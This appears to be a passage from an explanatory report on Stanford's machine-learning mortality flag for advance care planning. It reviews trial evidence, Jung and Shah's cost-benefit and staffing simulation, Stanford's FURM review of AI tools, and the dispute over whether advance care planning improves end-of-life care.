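Later accounts of the general medicine programme mostly count conversations. Seevaratnam, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from a Multi-Site, Team-Based Serious Illness Care Program Implementation*, report that 642 hospital medicine patients had one, compared with 4,707 in the cancer clinics. Stanford Medicine's application for an industry award, *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting* (2023), repeats the hospital figures from the case study but gives outcomes only for cancer patients. Kim, Low and colleagues, in *How Patient Centered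 Are Advance Care Planning Notes*, found that notes written in a structured template scored higher for patient-centredness than free-text notes (6.42 against 5.05). Better notes could help the next doctor, but none of these accounts shows whether flagged patients in general medicine received care closer to what they wanted.

The evidence from Stanford's cancer clinics is stronger, though it concerns a different model. This one predicts how long patients with metastatic cancer will live, using data including test results and the text of doctors' notes. Cancer clinicians receive a weekly email that lists upcoming patients and prioritizes those with a predicted survival of under two years and no documented prognosis. Care coaches, who are trained lay people, phone the priority patients and go through every part of the conversation guide except prognosis, which they leave to the clinician.

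*Use of Machine Learning and Lay Care Coaches* (2022) compared two clinics that had the emails and coaches with two that did not. *Automated patient selection and care coaches to increase advance care planning* (Gensheimer, Teuteberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized study in which cancer doctors joined the programme in random order over six months, with those still waiting as the comparison group. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because the first study's are shares of patients at the end of the study and the second's are shares of visits.

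| What clinicians or coaches documented | With model and coaches | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Two-group study: any ACP | 35% | 3% |
| Two-group study: prognosis | 27% | 1% |
| Randomized study: any ACP | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| Randomized study: prognosis within 14 days | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Randomized study: any ACP, priority patients | 24.2% | 4.0% |

The clinicians in the two comparison clinics had received the same training in serious illness conversations, but their rate stayed at 3%, so training alone was evidently not enough. However, neither study separates the effect of the model from that of the coaches. Stanford Medicine reports that coaches had increased documentation in one clinic before they had the model, but that doctors there did not keep doing their part and the coaches spent a lot of time reading charts to find suitable patients. The model may have helped mainly by sparing the coaches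 that work.

In the two-group study, the intensity of care near the end of life was similar in both sets of clinics. Patients whose clinician had written in the ACP form did receive less intensive care, but they may already have wanted less treatment, or may have declined slowly enough to leave time for a talk. Stanford Medicine's award application also reports fewer hospital deaths than expected among patients in the cancer pilot, with a ratio of actual to expected deaths of 0.54, compared with 0.74 for cancer patients overall. This ratio is hard to interpret as a measure of benefit, because a patient who chooses to go home with hospice care is no longer counted as a hospital death but does not necessarily live longer.

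### Trials elsewhere

Stanford's model is one of the few in palliative care to reach clinical use. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi et al., 2026) reviewed 121 studies and found that 21 involved prospective testing or clinical use. Seven were randomized trials or other studies of an intervention.

The University of Pennsylvania ran a randomized trial with 20,506 cancer patients. An algorithm predicted death within six months, and clinicians received text messages and weekly emails that compared their rate of conversations with their colleagues'. According to HealthITAnalytics' *Machine Learning-Triggered Reminders Improve End-of-Life Cancer Care*, the rate of conversations with high-risk patients rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or targeted drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%.

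This is better evidence of benefit than a count of conversations, because it concerns the treatment patients received. Cancer drugs given so late are unlikely to help and can make a patient's last days worse. The evidence is still indirect, since some of those patients may have wanted to keep trying. Conversations also became more common among patients whom the algorithm had not marked as high-risk. The messages seem to have changed clinicians' habits generally, so the predictions cannot explain all of the improvement.

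Studies of general hospital patients are closer to Stanford's flag. In *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a researcher at a community hospital in St Louis messaged doctors each morning about up to four patients at high risk of dying or entering hospice within 30 days. Doctors documented a discussion of goals with 100 of 168 such patients, compared with 27 of 168 similar patients at nearby hospitals. Eleven patients in the first group and 18 in the second died within 30 days of admission, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readmissions did not change significantly either.

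The rate of 60% is far above Stanford's 10%, but the two hospitals counted different things. Chi and colleagues accepted any clearly documented discussion of goals or resuscitation, while Stanford counted conversations that followed its guide. The hospitals also delivered the predictions differently, and a doctor can ignore a flag in a column more easily than a message from a colleague who asks for a reply.

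The health system in St Louis later extended the programme to eight hospitals. *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors responded to 93% of the messages. Where a patient had no earlier discussion on record, 54% of the responding doctors chose to start one, and another 24% asked the palliative care team to do it. Discussions rose from 1.2% of all hospital encounters in 2021 to 6.7% in 2024, and palliative care consultations rose from 2.2% to 3.6%. The ratio of actual to expected deaths fell from 0.92 to 0.62. These are before-and-after figures that begin in a pandemic year, and the hospitals expanded their palliative care services at the same time. Saleska and colleagues consider the extra staffing essential to the programme.

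A randomized trial published in June 2026 selected patients by their planned treatment instead of using a mortality model. HealthDay's *Patient-, Clinician-Directed Nudges Increase Rates of Serious Illness Conversations* (2026) reports that the researchers chose cancer patients who were about to start a treatment associated with a poor prognosis, and sent reminders to the clinician, the patient, both or neither. Among the 1,051 patients, reminders to both raised the odds of a documented serious illness conversation within 60 days by 79%, according to Cancer Health's *Well-Timed Nudges Help Care Providers*. Reminders to only the clinician or only the patient had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The trial did not compare this way of choosing patients with a predictive model, but it suggests that in cancer care the planned treatment may sometimes be enough to identify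 who needs the conversation.

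## Why an accurate model may bring little benefit: Shah's analysis

While Stanford Hospital was planning the flag for general medicine, some of the people involved tried to estimate how much good it could do. Jung and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, published their estimate in December 2020. They treated the model as a screening test, which is worth running only if acting on a positive result does more good than harm and someone has time to act.

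### The model and the nurse

The researchers trained a gradient boosted model on 97,683 admissions to Stanford Hospital between 2010 and 2017. The patient died within a year in 17.6% of these admissions. The model used age, gender, and counts of diagnoses, drug orders and types of visit from the year before admission. It had 63,043 inputs, while the model that Lu and colleagues later audited had 13,189, so the two were probably different versions.

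Death was again a proxy target, so the researchers also needed someone to judge who was suitable for ACP. Over two months in the first half of 2019, an experienced palliative care nurse read the charts of newly admitted patients in random order, without seeing any predictions. The nurse said whether each patient's death in the next 12 months would be a surprise, as doctors later did in the audit. In 52 of the 178 usable reviews (29.2%), the nurse would not have been surprised, and the researchers counted those patients as suitable. Measured against the nurse's answers, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.92).

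This was a fairer check than the 2018 chart review, which covered only flagged patients.

### What a correct flag is worth

Jung and colleagues measured the value of the conversations in health care spending. In a randomized trial with data from 2002 and 2003, care in the six months after discharge cost $14,486 per patient for hospital patients who saw a palliative care team and $21,252 for those who received usual care. The researchers subtracted the price of the consultation from the difference, adjusted for inflation, and estimated a saving of $8,472 for each suitable patient who has ACP. They assumed that ACP with an unsuitable patient saves nothing and costs $3,324, the approximate price of the consultation in current money.

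The net benefit of using the model, compared with offering ACP to nobody, is then:

gain per admission = *s* × recall × $8,472 − (1 − *s*) × false-positive rate × $3,324

Here *s* is the share of patients who are suitable for ACP (0.292), recall is the share of suitable patients whom the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unsuitable patients whom it flags. If a threshold catches 70% of suitable patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, the correct flags save about $1,732 per admission and the wrong ones cost about $353, for a net gain of about $1,379.

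The next table applies the formula to some simple policies. The gains are calculations from the paper's figures.

| Policy | Gain per admission |
|---|---|
| Offer ACP to nobody | $0 |
| Offer ACP to everyone | about $120 |
| Use the Stanford model, with ACP for every flagged patient | about $1,373 |
| Use a perfect model | about $2,474 |

On the same figures, the break-even precision is about 28%. If a share *p* of flagged patients is suitable, acting on the flags pays off when *p* × $8,472 is more than (1 − *p*) × $3,324. Offering ACP to everyone would also pay off, but only slightly, since 29.2% of all the patients were suitable.

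The 2018 paper reported recall at 90% precision, which is much stricter than these values require. Lowering the threshold adds patients, and is worthwhile as long as more than 28% of those added are suitable. This assumes that staff can talk to all of them.

### From a flag to a finished conversation

Jung and colleagues then simulated what happens when staff can't. For each simulated day, they drew a number of admissions from the hospital's real daily totals, which averaged 9.4, picked that many patients at random from the 178, and calculated the gain at every threshold. They ran 5,000 such days with no obstacles to get a best case, then added obstacles.

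Some suitable patients could not have ACP for non-medical reasons, such as having turned down earlier attempts to talk. Staff could complete only a fixed number of conversations a day. Each conversation also took time to arrange, often because relatives had to come in, and the patient might go home before it took place. The researchers drew a random time to completion for each patient and compared it with the patient's actual length of stay. Fifty-seven percent of stays lasted three days or less.

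| Obstacle | Share of best-case gain that remains |
|---|---|
| 30% of suitable patients can't have ACP for non-medical reasons | just under 75% |
| Staff can complete one ACP a day | just under 50% |
| ACP takes two days on average | about 75% |
| ACP takes four days on average | 62.5% |
| Combined: 10% can't have ACP, three a day, two days on average | about 65% |
| Combined, with half of the missed patients reached after discharge | 76% |
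| Combined, with all of the missed patients reached after discharge | 90.5% |

The last figure stays below 100% because following patients up at home does not help with those who don't want the conversation.

The researchers also asked whether the hospital should add capacity on the ward or follow patients up after discharge. Whatever the starting capacity, an outpatient service that reached half of the missed patients brought more benefit than one extra conversation a day in the hospital. On average only about 2.7 suitable patients arrive each day, and the model misses some of them, so a fourth or fifth daily slot would usually go unused. An extra slot also doesn't help a patient who goes home before the family can visit. An outpatient service can reach that patient and those whom staff were too busy to see. But Jung and colleagues assumed that the service would reach half of the missed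 patients, and they did not compare what the two options would cost.

The simulation probably overestimated the hospital's capacity to act on the model's predictions. Its daily limit applied only to suitable patients, but on a real ward false alarms would also take up staff time. The lowest capacity the researchers tried was one conversation a day, about twice the rate that general medicine staff later documented.

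The figures also suggest that better prediction would be valuable. A perfect model would be worth about $1,100 more per admission than the Stanford model, while the combined obstacles cost about $480. But a perfect model would have to match one nurse's opinion every time, which is not a realistic goal, and a hospital can start an outpatient service without waiting for a better model.

### Shah's general argument

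Shah had made the broader case in a 2019 *JAMA* article, *Making Machine Learning Models Clinically Useful*. A colleague's post on the OHDSI forum, a site for health data researchers, describes the article as a challenge to look past discrimination (how well a model ranks patients) and calibration, and evaluate the consequences of using a model.

In an interview for *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Shah said that usefulness depends on the model, on the hospital's policy and capacity to act, and on whether the action does more good than harm. His example of a model that meets all three conditions is the standard equation for a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. It predicts well, most hospitals have a rule for what level of risk calls for a statin, and statins are widely available and help most people who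 take them.

ACP is much harder to deliver than a pill. Shah described the work behind each saving as "let's say, 21 steps, three human beings, and seven handoffs" over 48 hours. The savings looked achievable, since "even if we're only correct one out of three times, we break even". One in three is a slightly cautious rounding of the 28% above. Shah said that without the study, Stanford Hospital might simply have paid for more ACP on the wards.

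The argument also applies to fairness. A model might predict missed appointments equally well for every ethnic group. A clinic could then double-book the patients it flags or offer them transport, which would affect them very differently. Shah thinks researchers spend too much time checking whether predictions are equally accurate and too little checking whether the resulting action helps everyone equally.

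### Reviewing other AI tools

Stanford Health Care, where Shah is chief data scientist, has turned this way of thinking into a routine review. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe a process for finding "fair, useful and reliable" AI models, which the hospital requires for every proposed AI system. Reviewers start by asking what problem the system would solve, what it would cost and whom it might harm. They use simulation software called APLUS, which combines a model's performance with staff capacity and the value of each outcome, much as Jung and colleagues did. If the project looks worthwhile, they work out how to install the system and measure its effects. They recommend running a model silently at first, so they can check its output before any doctor sees it.

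Two of the first six projects went ahead:

| Project | Patients affected per year | Went ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for narrowed leg arteries | about 1,400 | Yes |
| Improving documentation and billing codes for inpatients | about 35,000 | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | about 5,800 | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | No |
| Finding a type of heart attack in the emergency department | about 150 | No |
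| Identifying sepsis caught in hospital | about 2,700 | No |

Callahan and colleagues give mostly financial and scale-related reasons for stopping. The heart attack project would have reached too few patients to justify its cost, and the plan for cancer patients required full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group. Shah made the same point in Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024) and added that hospitals risk "pilotitis", in which one pilot after another goes nowhere, if they skip such checks.

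A project can pass the review without doing much for patients. The billing project was financially sustainable, but the ethics reviewers warned that it could raise what patients pay. The hospital also made an exception for a tool that uses GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to draft doctors' replies to patients' messages. The reviewers checked its ethics but decided they did not need to estimate its usefulness, which seems at odds with Shah's argument.

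In 2025 and 2026 Shah's group applied similar reasoning to language models. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* compares judging such a model by its medical exam scores to judging a driver by a written test, and cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations used real patient data. Shah and colleagues then tested AI agents on hospital paperwork, such as getting approval for a treatment. According to Stanford Medicine's *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026), one agent got 82.8% of the individual steps right, but a different agent had the best result for whole tasks, at 36.3%. These figures date from April 2026, and newer agents may do better. In October 2026 Shah and Jonathan Chen published *Measuring What Medical AI Can Actually Do*, a Stanford HAI article that looks back on three years of building harder and more realistic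 tests.

### How solid the savings are

The weakest part of the 2020 analysis is the $8,472 saving, which comes from a trial of consultations with specialist palliative care teams. Those teams also treat pain and other symptoms. At Stanford, the general medicine staff were to hold the conversations themselves, which probably costs less than a specialist consultation but may also save less.

Jung and colleagues tested their assumptions by varying each of the four costs behind the formula by 10%. They report the effect on total spending per patient, but the effect on the saving is far larger. If the estimated cost of a suitable patient with ACP is 10% too low and the estimated cost without ACP is 10% too high, the saving shrinks to about $1,900 and the break-even precision rises from 28% to 64%. If both errors are reversed, the saving is about $15,000. So the order of the policies in the table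 above could easily change.

Spending is also an odd way to judge a conversation about what a patient wants, because a patient who asks for every possible treatment and gets it would count as a failure. The researchers accept this, and say that they used cost because there is no standard measure of unwanted care avoided. They give most results as percentages of the best case so that readers can apply them to other measures, but the percentages also depend on the values used. If talking to an unsuitable patient did no harm and cost nothing, offering ACP to everyone would match a perfect model. The model is therefore useful mainly because staff time is scarce.

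The labels are another weak point. They come from a single nurse, who judged how likely patients were to die rather than whether they would benefit from a conversation.

Finally, the analysis compares using the flag with a hospital where nobody has ACP, although doctors were already having some of these conversations. Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, avoided this problem in a similar study of two hospitals in Sherbrooke, Quebec. They measured benefit in code status orders, which record whether a patient wants resuscitation or a breathing tube. Doctors had written such an order without any alert in 69% of the hospital stays of patients who died within a year of admission.

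Taseen and Ethier then compared four mortality models with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86, setting each to flag 10% of admissions and assuming that doctors would act on every alert. The best model would have added orders in another 10.7% of the stays of patients who died, and the worst in another 5.4%. The best needed 5.4 alerts to produce one extra order for a dying patient, and the worst needed 10.9. To weigh this against doctors' time, they used the ratio of orders doctors already wrote for patients who lived to orders they wrote for patients who died. By that standard, only two of the four models improved on usual care.

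This supports Shah's argument with different data and without dollar values. All four models had respectable AUROCs, but two weren't worth using. Prediction still mattered, since the best results came from the model with by far the most inputs, including diagnoses.

### The dispute over ACP itself

All of these calculations assume that ACP helps patients. Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, argue that it does not improve end-of-life care. They are palliative care doctors, and CAPC supported Meier's work, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the field.

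They cite the 2018 review of 80 earlier reviews, a later review of 62 high-quality articles, and five large randomized trials. The trials covered patients with cancer, nursing home residents, older people in primary care, adults with serious illness and patients with heart failure, about 15,000 people in all. None found a meaningful difference in patients' use of health care, their quality of life or how well their care matched their goals.

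Morrison and colleagues think the reason is that advance care planning (ACP) works only if eight things go right. Patients must know what they would want in a situation they have never faced, and clinicians must draw this out of them and write it down. Years later, somebody must find the record, the patient's wishes must not have changed, and relatives must decide as the patient would have. Doctors must then honour the decision, and the health system must provide the care. Even if each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would succeed only 43% of the time.

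They also argue that continuing with ACP takes hospitals' effort away from other care to count conversations, and can let an old document replace a fresh discussion, as happened in overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. They would rather have patients name someone they trust to decide for them, and train clinicians to talk well when a real decision comes up.

Supporters of ACP reply that it needs improving. In *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, a letter about an earlier editorial of Morrison's, Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues share the disappointment with the research but reject the conclusion. In *The development and feasibility study of Multidisciplinary Timely Undertaken Advance Care Planning*, a Dutch team suggests involving clinicians in recording the reasons behind a patient's wishes. Rebecca Sudore and other researchers who run ACP trials answered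 the 2021 article directly. They argued that ACP should focus on preparing patients and those close to them for later conversations and decisions, according to UCSF Geriatrics' summary, *Dr. Sudore and ACP Trialist Group published a Response in JAMA Viewpoint*.

Morrison and colleagues propose something similar. When the two sides met on the GeriPal podcast in 2022, the hosts were surprised by how much their guests agreed. Much of the remaining dispute is about which outcomes matter. Sudore and colleagues emphasize the evidence that ACP spares relatives anxiety and complicated grief, while Morrison's group looks mainly for changes in the care that patients receive.

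The criticism applies less to Stanford's flag than to ACP in general. Morrison and colleagues object most to healthy people making plans for hypothetical illnesses. The patients Stanford flags are already in hospital, most of them seriously ill, and the conversation guide covers their present goals and fears as well as the future. But two of the five trials were in patients with advanced cancer or other serious illness, so we can't assume that ACP helps patients just because they are close to death.

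The finding that ACP made no meaningful difference to health care use weakens Shah's calculation the most. If the same is true of the conversations at Stanford, the $8,472 saving disappears and every conversation is a net cost, however precise the model is. The fall in late cancer treatment in the Pennsylvania trial is some evidence that such conversations can reduce health care use. Without a saving, the case for the flag would have to rest on outcomes that Jung and colleagues did not price, such as whether patients feel heard and whether their families cope better afterwards.
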